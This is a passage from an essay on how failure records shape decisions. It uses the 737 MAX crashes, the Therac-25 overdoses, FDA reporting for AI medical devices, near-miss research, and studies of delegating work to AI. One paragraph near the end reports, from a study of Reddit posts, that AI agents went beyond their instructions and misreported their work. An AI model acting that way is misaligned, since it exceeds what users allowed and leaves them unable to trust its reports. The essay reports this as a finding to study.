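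Flights 043 and 610 had already given some reason to doubt the figure. Flight 043's crew cut the power only after 12 activations, about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and Flight 610's crew never did. Neither crew had read a warning, so their performance does not show how an informed crew would do. But the directive could not silence the stick shaker or the other alarms that had made the fault hard to recognise. HMG Aerospace's *MCAS failure could have caused 15 more MAX crashes* reports that Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee investigating the crashes, later called the assumption "tragically wrong".

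### Why Ethiopian 302 still crashed

On Flight 302 the two angle-of-attack sensors agreed during the take-off run, so the pilots had no sign of a fault before they left the ground. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and MCAS then pushed the nose down.

The preliminary findings that KNKT summarises show that the crew knew about the switches and used them. By then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots could not move it back by hand. The engines were still near take-off power, and the faster an aircraft flies, the more force it takes to turn the hand wheel. The pilots turned the electric power back on, which let them use the electric trim but also let MCAS move the stabiliser again. The aircraft went into a dive they could not recover from and crashed six minutes after take-off.

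The crew of Flight 043 had succeeded with the same switches because they could still move the stabiliser by hand. The warning had mentioned that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the forces on the controls before switching it off. On Flight 302 the procedure's success depended on that step, which the crew had to take within a few minutes, close to the ground and with several alarms going off.

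### Three investigators on the crew's part

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau attributed the crash to MCAS in its final report, published in December 2022. The American and French investigators agreed MCAS had contributed, but thought the report neglected what the pilots did. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB believed the probable cause should also include how the crew managed the flight and how poorly the airline had prepared for such a failure.

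The NTSB published its comments itself because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of its report (NTSB, 2022), and it later objected to several of the report's findings (NTSB, 2023). The French agency asked for more analysis of the first part of the flight, between the sensor's failure and MCAS's first action, when the crew had false warnings to deal with but could still control the aircraft normally (BEA, 2023). According to AVweb's *French Investigators Join NTSB In Criticizing Ethiopian 737 Max Report*, both agencies had been asking for the report to cover the crew more fully since they began commenting on drafts in January 2021.

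Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered even more than the design. National interests may have influenced the dispute, since Boeing is American and the Ethiopian state owns the airline. They explain less about the French position, because France is home to Airbus, Boeing's main competitor.

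The American and French criticism applies to the warning as well as to the pilots. If the airline had not prepared its crews well, sending it the directive was not enough to make them ready. And if other crews would make the same mistakes under such pressure, the FAA should have expected more than one crew in 100 to fail.

### Warning crews or grounding the aircraft

A warning leaves the aircraft in service and relies on each crew to recognise the fault and deal with it in time. Grounding the aircraft means passengers' safety no longer depends on the crew's performance. The engineers at Manado and Denpasar had faced the same choice with a single aircraft, and only the one at Denpasar held it back. The sensor he fitted was worse than the one he removed, so grounding an aircraft does not guarantee a good repair.

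The case for warning crews rather than grounding the MAX was stronger in November 2018 than it looks now. Only one MAX had crashed. It had a wrongly calibrated sensor and poor log entries, and its airline had kept flying it with a recurring fault. Grounding every MAX would have disrupted airlines around the world for what might have been one operator's maintenance problem.

But according to the directive, a false reading from a single sensor could set off the nose-down movements. Every MAX had this design weakness, and better maintenance could not rule out a false reading, because a working sensor can fail just after take-off. Airlines could add the warning to their manuals, but only Boeing could repair the software, and it had not finished by March. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by its Democratic staff,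 blames Boeing's design and its faulty assumptions about pilots, and criticises the FAA for failing to supervise the company.

The FAA made its estimate to decide how quickly Boeing had to finish the fix, so the estimate did not settle whether to ground the aircraft. To justify flying in the meantime, the FAA needed good evidence that crews who had read the directive could carry it out. It could have tested this by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with all the alarms sounding and counting how many recovered.

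The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, according to the House Transportation Committee (2020). Roll Call reports that a second risk assessment led to the decision. The aircraft stayed grounded in the United States until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading, and the FAA required pilots to practise handling an MCAS failure in a simulator.

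## Therac-25 and AI medical devices: failures known to the manufacturer

Every airline flying the 737 MAX used the software behind its two crashes, and only Boeing could change it. Hospitals using the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, had been in a similar position more than 30 years earlier. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation. After the third and fourth overdoses, the manufacturer told the hospitals concerned that it knew of no other cases, although it had already investigated one.

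The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, and Clark Turner, a lawyer who was studying for a doctorate under her. They worked from lawsuits, letters and regulators' files, and could learn little about how the manufacturer had developed the software.

### A machine that displayed too low a dose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, installed 11 Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. For shallow tumours, the machine spread out a beam of electrons and aimed it at the patient. For deeper ones, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, the concentrated beam could reach the patient. Earlier models had separate circuits and mechanical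 locks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software in the Therac-25.

Investigators eventually found two faults in the Therac-25's software. If an operator typed the code for X-rays and then corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, part of the program did not register the correction. The program also skipped a check of the turntable's position once in every 256 passes through a routine, so an operator who pressed a button at that moment could turn on the beam with the turntable in the wrong place.

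Both faults depended on exact timing. A hospital could treat hundreds of patients without seeing either, and engineers who tested the machine after an accident found nothing wrong. The overdose overloaded the sensors that measured the dose, so the console displayed a dose that was too low, or none at all. Operators saw low readings constantly, and a therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. Operators normally pressed P, for "proceed", and tried again.

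### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, the unit of absorbed radiation then in use.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower than in 1987 | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
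| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Already terminally ill; died of complications in April |

In Marietta, the patient told the technician "You burned me", and the technician replied that this was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. The patient's doctors kept sending her for treatment on the same machine. She sued, and according to Still, AECL received formal notice in November 1985. AECL later told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, that it had first heard of the injury in March 1986, apart from "some rather odd questions"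 from Still. Either way, AECL did not investigate when the lawsuit was filed.

In Hamilton, seven weeks after the first overdose, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator pressed P until it shut down completely. Staff treated six more patients that day. They took the machine out of service after the injured patient came back three days later with burning and swelling. AECL sent an engineer, who could not reproduce the failure, and the company attributed it to a faulty switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL wrote to four American hospitals asking them to check the position by eye before each treatment, but did not mention that a patient had been hurt.

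AECL then modified the switch system and told hospitals that the machine was safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", or a factor of 100,000, but it told the FDA that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Canada's radiation regulator wanted the machine to shut down after a dose fault instead of letting operators proceed, but AECL only cut the number of retries from five to three. The regulator and a consultant hired by the clinic both called for an independent sensor on the turntable, but AECL did not fit one.

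In Yakima, a patient developed a striped burn on her hip. Staff did not at first recognise the burn as abnormal, so she continued treatment until her course ended in early January 1986. They looked for other causes, and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. On 31 January they wrote to AECL. The company replied with two pages of reasons why the machine could not have caused the burn, and added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". The hospital recorded the cause as unknown. Leveson and Turner report that the hospital's physicist later explained that staff had ruled out an overdose partly because AECL had promised a large improvement in safety. AECL had based that promise on its guess that a switch had caused an earlier injury.

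The hospital in Tyler had treated more than 500 patients on its Therac-25 in the two years before its first accident. The operator corrected the treatment mode from X (X-ray) to E (electron) and turned on the beam, and the console displayed "Malfunction 54" and a low dose. She pressed P to proceed. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so she did not know the patient was trying to get up. A doctor suspected an electric shock, and staff used the machine for the rest of the day.

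AECL's engineers arrived the next day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and reportedly told the hospital that an overdose was impossible. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, asked them whether they knew of any other overexposures. By his account, they and the company's quality assurance manager told him there had been none. They suggested an electrical fault as the cause, but an engineering firm found none, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April.

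Four days later the same operator made the same correction, saw the same message and heard the patient moaning. Hager took the machine out of service immediately.

In a letter on 15 April, AECL told every hospital with a Therac to remove the key that moved the cursor up and tape over its contacts. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger, and made AECL write again. Hospitals kept treating patients with this precaution in place for another nine months, while AECL and the FDA exchanged drafts of a repair plan.

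In January 1987 the second software fault injured another patient in Yakima. AECL warned users to check the turntable, and nine days after the accident it phoned them with detailed instructions. According to Leveson and Turner, an AECL manager said the changes planned after Tyler, but not yet installed, would have prevented the accident. An FDA official thought the same fault had probably caused the Hamilton overdose, in which case AECL's new switches had not solved the problem. The Yakima man's burn had the same stripes as that of a woman treated there a year earlier, so the hospital examined her again and concluded that she too had received an overdose. In February the American and Canadian regulators had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the advice stood until August.

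### What AECL could have told Hager

Babcock & Wilcox's customers never learned of the dispute over its memos, so they didn't know to ask about it. About two weeks before his hospital resumed treatment, Hager, in contrast, questioned the company best placed to know.

The wrong answer may not have been a lie. FDA investigators found that AECL had no mechanism for following up reports of suspected accidents, and its staff may have thought of Hamilton as a switch problem they had already solved. This explains the letter to Yakima better than the answer to Hager, because Hager had asked about overexposures from any cause, and AECL had sent an engineer to Hamilton to investigate one.

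A truthful answer from AECL in March would probably have saved the second Tyler patient. Hager stopped the machine as soon as he had two burned patients. If AECL had told him about Hamilton and the Georgia lawsuit, he would have known of three and had good reason to doubt the electric shock theory.

### The physicists and the users' group

Hager then found the fault himself. He and the operator repeated what she had done until they could produce Malfunction 54, which took practice because it depended on typing quickly. When an AECL engineer phoned to say he could not reproduce it, Hager explained how fast to type.

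The news spread by word of mouth to hospitals with the Therac-20, an older model that shared some of the software. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew whenever a new class of students began using the machine. He worked out that the students were triggering the same fault by correcting entries in unusual ways. The Therac-20's separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so nobody had been hurt. Borger told the FDA, which told other Therac-20 users.

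Therac-25 users formed a group, which first met at a medical physicists' conference in the summer of 1986. Everyone there complained about how little information they were getting. AECL's representative answered that the company did not want to spread rumours and had no policy to "keep things quiet". Some hospitals had already added their own safety devices. AECL called the one added in Vancouver redundant, but the other users disagreed. The group's newsletter now allowed Still, whose question in 1985 had produced no result, to describe his hospital's problems with the machine.

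In March 1987 the users met AECL and regulators from both countries, went through all six accidents and listed the changes they wanted. A Canadian regulator who took part said they reached agreement in a day. AECL accepted three of the hardware changes but refused to let users see the program's source code.

### Who reports to whom

In 1985 American manufacturers and importers of medical devices had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either, but hospitals did not. The FDA first heard about the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department, and apparently learned of the Marietta accident only later. Leveson and Turner cite a study by Congress's auditors that found the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. In 1990 Congress required health-care facilities to report incidents to the manufacturer and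 the FDA.

The present regulation dates from 1995. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events. A manufacturer must report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. Most reports have a 30-day deadline, but events that need action to prevent a serious danger to the public have a five-day deadline. The reports go into MAUDE, a public FDA database that the agency updates every three months. Reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients, according to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*.

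These rules would have helped some of the Therac-25 hospitals more than others. Staff in Marietta and Yakima might not have filed a report, because they did not believe the machine had caused the injuries. But AECL had told the FDA about Hamilton in 1985, so with a public database Hager could have checked the company's answer in March 1986. He would have read about a faulty switch that AECL said it had replaced. That explanation had been enough to reassure staff in Yakima.

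By law, a hospital's reports of device failures go to the manufacturer and the FDA, not to other hospitals with the same device, so those hospitals still have to search for them. *Current challenges* describes a search of several regulators' databases for failures of AI devices and calls the work "highly burdensome", because device names and terms differed and there were no codes for AI. Checking one named product is easier, but the FDA's MAUDE database does not record how often people use a device, so a hospital can't tell from 50 reports alone whether a product is dangerous or just widely used.

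### Few reports, mostly about a few products

Babic and colleagues matched MAUDE reports to 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared through premarket notification. This route, which the Therac-25 also took to the American market, requires a company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The researchers found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Nearly two-thirds concerned either laboratory systems that identify microbes or blood glucose monitors that work with a phone app.

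Babic and colleagues report that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports on AI devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. Their breakdown by product type does not fit that figure. The four types with the most reports account for 776 of the 943, or 82%, so the reports may be no more concentrated than those for other devices. They also warn against treating a high count as a sign of a bad product, since some manufacturers may report more diligently.

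A low number of reports is not reassuring either. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had only two reports, but both were about failures to send emergency alerts to the right people.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched MAUDE and collected field safety notices, in which manufacturers announce corrective action, from regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing in either source for 826 of the devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903, a median of 458 days after authorisation.

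Of those 43 recalled devices, 22 were among the 826 with no reports or notices. Unless the researchers' search by name missed some records, a hospital that checked both sources before buying would have found no warning for about half of the devices that were later recalled.

Recalls were ten times as common among the 77 devices with a report or notice (27%) as among those without one (2.7%). This does not establish that reports give early warning, because the study did not record whether the report or notice came before the recall. A field safety notice may itself be the recall announcement.

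Devices whose reports or notices were classed as "insufficient information" had about three times the rate of recall in the study's statistical model, although the margin of error included no effect. Half of those 18 devices were recalled, so a hospital should not assume that a vague report describes a trivial problem.

### What a report about one patient leaves out

MAUDE's forms are designed for reporting an event that happened to somebody, but many AI failures are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease when only 30 of them have it. The program is badly wrong, but nobody would file a report about any one patient, because one in five patients with an 80% chance should turn out to be healthy and no single result proves the error.

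A program's accuracy can decline through drift, either because the link between patients' characteristics and their illnesses changes or because a hospital uses it on patients unlike those whose data trained it. Neither counts as a reportable event. Doctors who find a program unhelpful may also ignore it without telling the manufacturer or the FDA.

None of the 943 reports recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices generally. Manufacturers can't always supply the missing information. DarioHealth, which makes the glucose monitor, wrote in one report that the user had refused to help it find the problem.

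Some reports also attribute harm to a device that didn't cause it. The 943 reports include only two deaths, both described as unrelated to the glucose monitor the patients had used. In another case, a HeartFlow heart analysis gave a patient a false negative, and the patient later had serious chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The company traced the error to an analyst, not its software. Babic and colleagues suggest independent investigation of deaths and serious injuries before anyone files a report, so that readers can trust the stated cause.

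Waiting for findings before publishing a report would make the database more accurate, but the Therac-25 accidents are a strong argument for the FDA to publish the report first and add the findings later. Investigators never established which fault had injured the patients in Marietta and Hamilton, and the hospital in Yakima took a year to connect its first injury to the machine. Hager needed to know that other patients had been burned, even if nobody could yet explain why.

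### Updates and recalls

An old report may describe software that the manufacturer has since replaced. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of medical AI failures, cites a 2026 analysis that found 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received new software versions. To judge whether a failure still matters, a hospital needs to know which version was running. The hospital could sometimes work this out from the date of the event, but Babic and colleagues found that date missing from 32% of reports.

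Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every three months about any significant change to a product's training data or the conditions of its use. Hospitals and doctors could then see how a device had changed since its makers first tested it. They also discuss labels that list the kinds of patient on whom a device was tested. The makers of most devices now on sale do not disclose this information. The US health department has adopted a similar requirement for some software that helps clinicians make decisions. A hospital can learn from such a label that its patients differ from the test group, but not that the device's accuracy has begun to fall.

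When a manufacturer takes corrective action in Europe, it must issue a field safety notice, which national regulators publish online. Ren and colleagues counted 179 notices about the AI devices in their study, on subjects from labelling errors to faulty algorithms, but did not examine whether the clinicians using those devices had read them. The content of a notice also matters. AECL's letters of August 1985 and April 1986 both reached the hospitals and contained instructions, but AECL did not disclose in the first that a patient had been injured, or explain in the second why an arrow key was dangerous.

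## What people do with a failure record when they have it

Fritz Hager took his hospital's Therac-25 out of service as soon as it had burned a second patient. The managers of Davis-Besse kept their reactor running after every similar plant had found cracked nozzles. Knowing how both cases ended makes it hard to judge either reaction fairly, so we first need some idea of how much a failure record should change a decision.

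### How much a record should change

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one in ten systems of a certain type is unsafe, that unsafe systems fail 5% of their jobs and safe ones fail 0.5%, and that nobody can tell them apart by looking. Before a manager sees any record, the chance that a system will fail its next job is 0.95% (0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.5%).

The manager then learns that this system has done ten jobs and failed one of them. An unsafe system would have exactly that record about 31.5% of the time (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹), and a safe one about 4.8% of the time (10 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹). Bayes' rule combines these figures with the one-in-ten starting point:

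(0.1 × 0.315) ÷ (0.1 × 0.315 + 0.9 × 0.048) ≈ 0.42

So the chance that the system is unsafe rises from 10% to about 42%, and the risk on the next job to about 2.4%. The system is still more likely to be safe than unsafe, but the next job is two and a half times as risky as it seemed.

Ten jobs without a failure should change the manager's mind much less. They lower the chance that the system is unsafe to 6.5%, because even an unsafe system has a 60% chance of completing ten jobs without a failure. If staff record only one failure in five, a clean record barely lowers the chance that the system is unsafe, to 9.2%.

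| Record | Chance the system is unsafe if staff record every failure | Chance if they record one failure in five |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 10 jobs | 6.5% | 9.2% |
| One failure in 10 jobs | 42% | 51% |
| One failure in 100 jobs | 1.1% | 31% |

One failure in 100 jobs should make a manager less suspicious that a system is unsafe if the record is complete, since an unsafe system would have failed about five times. But if staff miss four failures in five, the same record should triple the manager's suspicion. A manager who hears only that a system "failed once" can't tell whether to worry more or less. Whoever passes on a failure record should include the number of jobs and an estimate of what share of failures get recorded. The jobs are usually easy to count, but estimating the share requires someone to check a sample of jobs for unrecorded failures.

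Whether the manager should stop the job also depends on the value of the job and the cost of a failure. If the job is worth £1,000 and a failure costs £50,000, the job is worth doing only while the risk is below 2%, so the manager should stop it after seeing the record of one failure in ten. If a failure costs £20,000, the limit is 5% and the manager should go ahead in either case, so someone who carries on after reading a failure record may still have understood it.

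### Near misses

People can easily count a near miss as a success because nothing bad happens. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested this by asking students and NASA staff to rate a manager whose project had ended in success, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, although only luck separated the near miss from a failure.

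In a second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course of action. Everyone received data on past failures, and one group also received a paragraph about near misses. That group was more willing to choose the riskier course, even though it had more information about the hazard.

This can be rational, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than it looked. But a few escapes are weak evidence. In the invented example, ten jobs without a failure lower the risk on the next one only from 0.95% to 0.79%. Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk people feel from the risk they would calculate, and argue that near misses make people feel safer.

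The effect extends beyond spacecraft. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, studied people facing floods and storms. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

The way someone describes a near miss can reverse its effect. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and made riskier decisions. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more likely to protect themselves. In an article for PreventionWeb, the researchers call these "resilient"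 and "vulnerable" near misses, and say that most events can be read either way. If a few trees happen to stop a mudslide just above a house, the owner may conclude that the house is in a safe place or that it was nearly destroyed.

Whoever writes the record therefore has some influence over what the reader does with it. Bert Dunn's memo about Davis-Besse, which warned about a reactor at full power, is a good model. Writers could also abuse this influence by describing every minor fault as a narrow escape from catastrophe, but readers would learn to ignore writers who did so.

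In October 2002, two flights before foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia, a piece of foam the size of a mailbox hit one of the shuttle Atlantis's booster rockets. The near miss could be read as a warning or as a sign that the shuttle could survive foam strikes. According to CBS News, NASA had a rule against debris hitting the orbiter but had never strictly enforced it. strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* contrasts NASA's minimal investigation of the Atlantis incident with the one that followed the loss of Columbia, in which a commission reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

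### Failed rocket launches

Even if organisations mostly ignore near misses, they may still learn from failures that nobody can mistake for success. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn*, looked for such learning in the history of space launches, which is unusually complete because a failed launch is hard to hide. Their data set covered 4,663 launch attempts by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik in 1957 to March 2004, according to Winnipeg Agilist's *celebrate failure part 1* (2012), a blog post that quotes the paper at length. More than 420 of the launches failed.

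Madsen and Desai estimated that past failures, whether an organisation's own or others', appeared to reduce the chance that its next launch would fail, while past successes had no measurable effect. According to strategy+business, they also estimated that organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures after a year, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

At those rates, half the knowledge from a failure would be gone in about six years, and half the knowledge from a success in about eight months. The second figure is doubtful, because if past successes had no measurable effect on launches, we can't learn much from the data about how fast that effect wore off.

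The main finding is also in doubt. Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* that the usual method in this field, which relates each outcome to running totals of past successes and past failures, can find learning where there is none. Their point can be illustrated with a rocket maker that never learns and whose launches fail at random. If its launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, every group except perhaps the last is a string of successes that ends in a failure. That failure always comes when the group's total of past successes is highest, so the method estimates that past successes make failure more likely. But the failure rate isn't rising, so the method has to offset this by estimating that past failures make failure less likely, which looks just like learning.

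Bennett and Snyder showed this with 1,000 simulated attempts, each with a 1% chance of failure. Six failed. With the method, each past failure appeared to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, more than the entire 1% risk. In simulations of this kind, nearly half the results passed the usual test of statistical significance, when only 5% should have.

Bennett and Snyder did not reanalyse the launch data, and they note that extra variables or a different form of the model can weaken the problem. Madsen and Desai's model was more complicated than the simulated one, so their result may survive, but it needs a new analysis before anyone relies on it. The journal Strategy Science (2026) gave Bennett and Snyder its best paper award. Its committee noted that field studies had long found learning from failure to be the exception, and concluded that those studies were more informative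 than statistical studies with this flaw.

Bennett and Snyder also used a different method to study liver transplant records, looking at how the outcome of one operation affected the next few. They found little evidence of learning. In some versions of the analysis, a failed operation made another failure more likely.

A failure is evidence that something is wrong with the system, which makes the next job look riskier. But it may also prompt somebody to fix the problem, which makes the next job safer. An assigner can't tell from the record alone which effect is larger, and should ask what changed after the failure before assuming that the organisation has learned from it.

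Even a good fix may not last. An article in The Space Review describes launch crews who developed special tools and procedures to prevent damage to a rocket's wiring, but the same damage happened again 12 years later. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) describes some likely reasons at a space research centre, where engineers had little time, documents had gaps, and people who remembered the failures had left.

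### Handover in nine hospitals

The best evidence that passing on information prevents harm comes from hospitals. Starmer, Spector and colleagues tested a handover method called I-PASS with junior doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back the main points, much as safety researchers recommend for shift handover in industry.

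The researchers counted errors at each hospital for six months, spent six months introducing the method, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The programme included workshops, role-playing, a standard written form and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers. Research nurses reviewed patients' records five days a week, and two doctors decided whether each incident was an error without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

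Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no comparison hospitals without the programme, so something else might have improved care over the same period. The nurses who collected the incidents also knew which period they were in. But the rate of unpreventable harm hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), which suggests that the patients had not simply become healthier or the nurses less thorough. Starmer and colleagues had also seen errors fall in an earlier study at a single hospital.

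The results varied a good deal between hospitals. At one, errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions. Without that hospital, the overall reduction would have been about 17%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one of the other three, errors rose from 22.1 to 26.0, possibly by chance.

I-PASS information is also easier to use than most failure records. The incoming doctor hears about a particular patient from someone who has just been treating that patient, and will have to act within hours. The handoff also includes a plan for what to do if things go wrong. A supervisor who opens a database of other sites' accidents has to work out whether any of them matters today. To apply the hospital result elsewhere, we should probably copy those conditions as well as the form.

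### Telling people how an AI system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether people do better when they know a program's weak spots. Most research on this subject at the time concerned programs that labelled things and left the decision to a person. They recruited 225 people online and assigned each person one of three tasks: spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had help from an AI program described to them as 90% accurate, and 25 had the same help plus warnings about the program's weak spots.

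Everyone labelled 30 items, ten of them from two categories in which the program did much worse than usual. The third group saw the program's accuracy for the item's category next to each of those ten. Cabrera and colleagues give an example of such a description from another field, which is that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time.

The warnings improved accuracy because people corrected more of the program's mistakes in the weak categories and relied on it more for everything else. They didn't report trusting it more or finding it more helpful, so the effect would not have shown up in a survey of their opinions.

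The benefits were uneven, though, and each group had only 25 people. A warning adds little when the mistake is already obvious. It also doesn't help people who can't do the task themselves, because someone who knows that a program confuses two species of bird still has to tell them apart. Earlier research that Cabrera and colleagues review suggests that more information is not always better. In one study, people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at noticing its errors, and explanations of a program's answers have sometimes led people to accept wrong ones.

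Participants in this experiment had the right warning on the screen when they needed it. Few people get a failure record in such a convenient form. The 737 MAX crews had to remember their warning while alarms were sounding. The participants were also checking individual answers, whereas someone who gives a job to an AI agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser) may see only the result.

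For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They found 4,367 that described at least one failure someone had met when delegating to an agent. Agents had gone beyond their instructions, misreported what they had done, or used up time and money without making progress. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because people post about whatever annoys or surprises them. The language model also missed about a third of the failures in a check against human readers.

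The researchers then showed descriptions of these failures to 73 experienced users. The users often could not recall failures without prompting, but a concrete scenario helped them remember. They also thought that the most serious kinds of failure were the hardest to notice. If they are right, a user's own memory is a poor failure record, because it is least complete for the most serious failures.

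Mittal and colleagues found that people who had encountered a particular failure rated it easier to notice than did people who had not. Encountering a failure may teach people what to look for, but people who are bad at spotting it would also report never having encountered it, which would produce the same pattern without any learning. The study did not test whether anyone could catch these failures in practice. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing a failure to half of the users, planting it in an agent's work, and counting how many in each half notice.

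Noticing the failure may not be enough either. In the controlled simulations in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people changed their minds about an AI system less than its results justified. They carried their opinion of it from one task to the next, and based their decisions to delegate on that opinion and their own confidence as well as on the system's accuracy.

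Someone who reads the record and adjusts their estimate of the risk in the right direction can still make the wrong decision if they adjust it too little. In the invented example, one failure in ten jobs should raise the manager's estimate from 0.95% to 2.4%. A manager who raises it by only half that amount gets about 1.7%, and if the limit is 2%, the job goes ahead.

### Giving up on a system too soon

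People can also overreact to a failure record. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for refusing to use a program after seeing it make a mistake, even when the alternative makes more mistakes. Replacing a system that has a 2.4% risk of failure with a tired employee who has a 4% risk makes the job more dangerous, but a manager may feel safer doing it because the employee's failures are not in the file.

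How much harm this does depends on how many safe systems fail by bad luck. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems like those in the invented example are unsafe, and the company drops any system that fails within its first ten jobs. It will drop about 40 unsafe systems and about 44 safe ones. More than half of the systems it drops are safe, and about 60 unsafe ones remain in use.

The company would do far better to run 100 jobs and drop any system that fails three or more. That would remove about 88 of the unsafe systems and only 13 of the safe ones. But each unsafe system would fail about five times during those jobs, so waiting makes sense only if the failures are harmless, as in a well-isolated test. For a radiotherapy machine treating patients, Hager's rule of stopping at once is better, even though it will sometimes stop a sound machine.

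Mistaken rejection also tends to last longer than mistaken trust. A manager who keeps using an unsafe system will eventually see it fail again, but one who has stopped using a safe system gets no new evidence about it. Unless somebody retests rejected systems, they will stay rejected because of their first failure.

A specific record can help with both errors. Participants who knew where Cabrera's program was weak could limit their doubts to those cases, so they relied on it more elsewhere. A bare report that a program "made mistakes" doesn't let people do that. People also carry opinions from one task to another, which could make this problem worse if a failure at one kind of work puts them off using the system for work it does well.

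### What the laboratory leaves out

No participant in these experiments had a boss waiting for the unit to start up. A participant who chooses the safer option loses little, while a supervisor who stops a job may have to explain the delay, pay idle workers and miss a target. After studying both shuttle accidents, Diane Vaughan warned that economic strain and schedule pressure still existed at NASA, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). Experiments without such pressure probably overstate how often a failure record leads someone to stop a job.

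The size of the error is hard to guess, and even its direction is uncertain. Supervisors can be blamed for an accident and may know the people who would get hurt, so they might take a warning more seriously than online volunteers sorting photographs of birds. NASA staff rated managers much as students did, which suggests that professional experience alone doesn't remove the near-miss effect, but the staff were judging somebody else's project.

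Real decisions also come partway through a job. By the time a warning arrives, the crew may have spent hours preparing, and stopping means abandoning a plan that seems to be working. Aviation researchers have found that the closer pilots are to the airport, the more likely they are to fly through a thunderstorm instead of round it. Most of the experiments above present a fresh choice, with the relevant information on one screen and nothing else to attend to.

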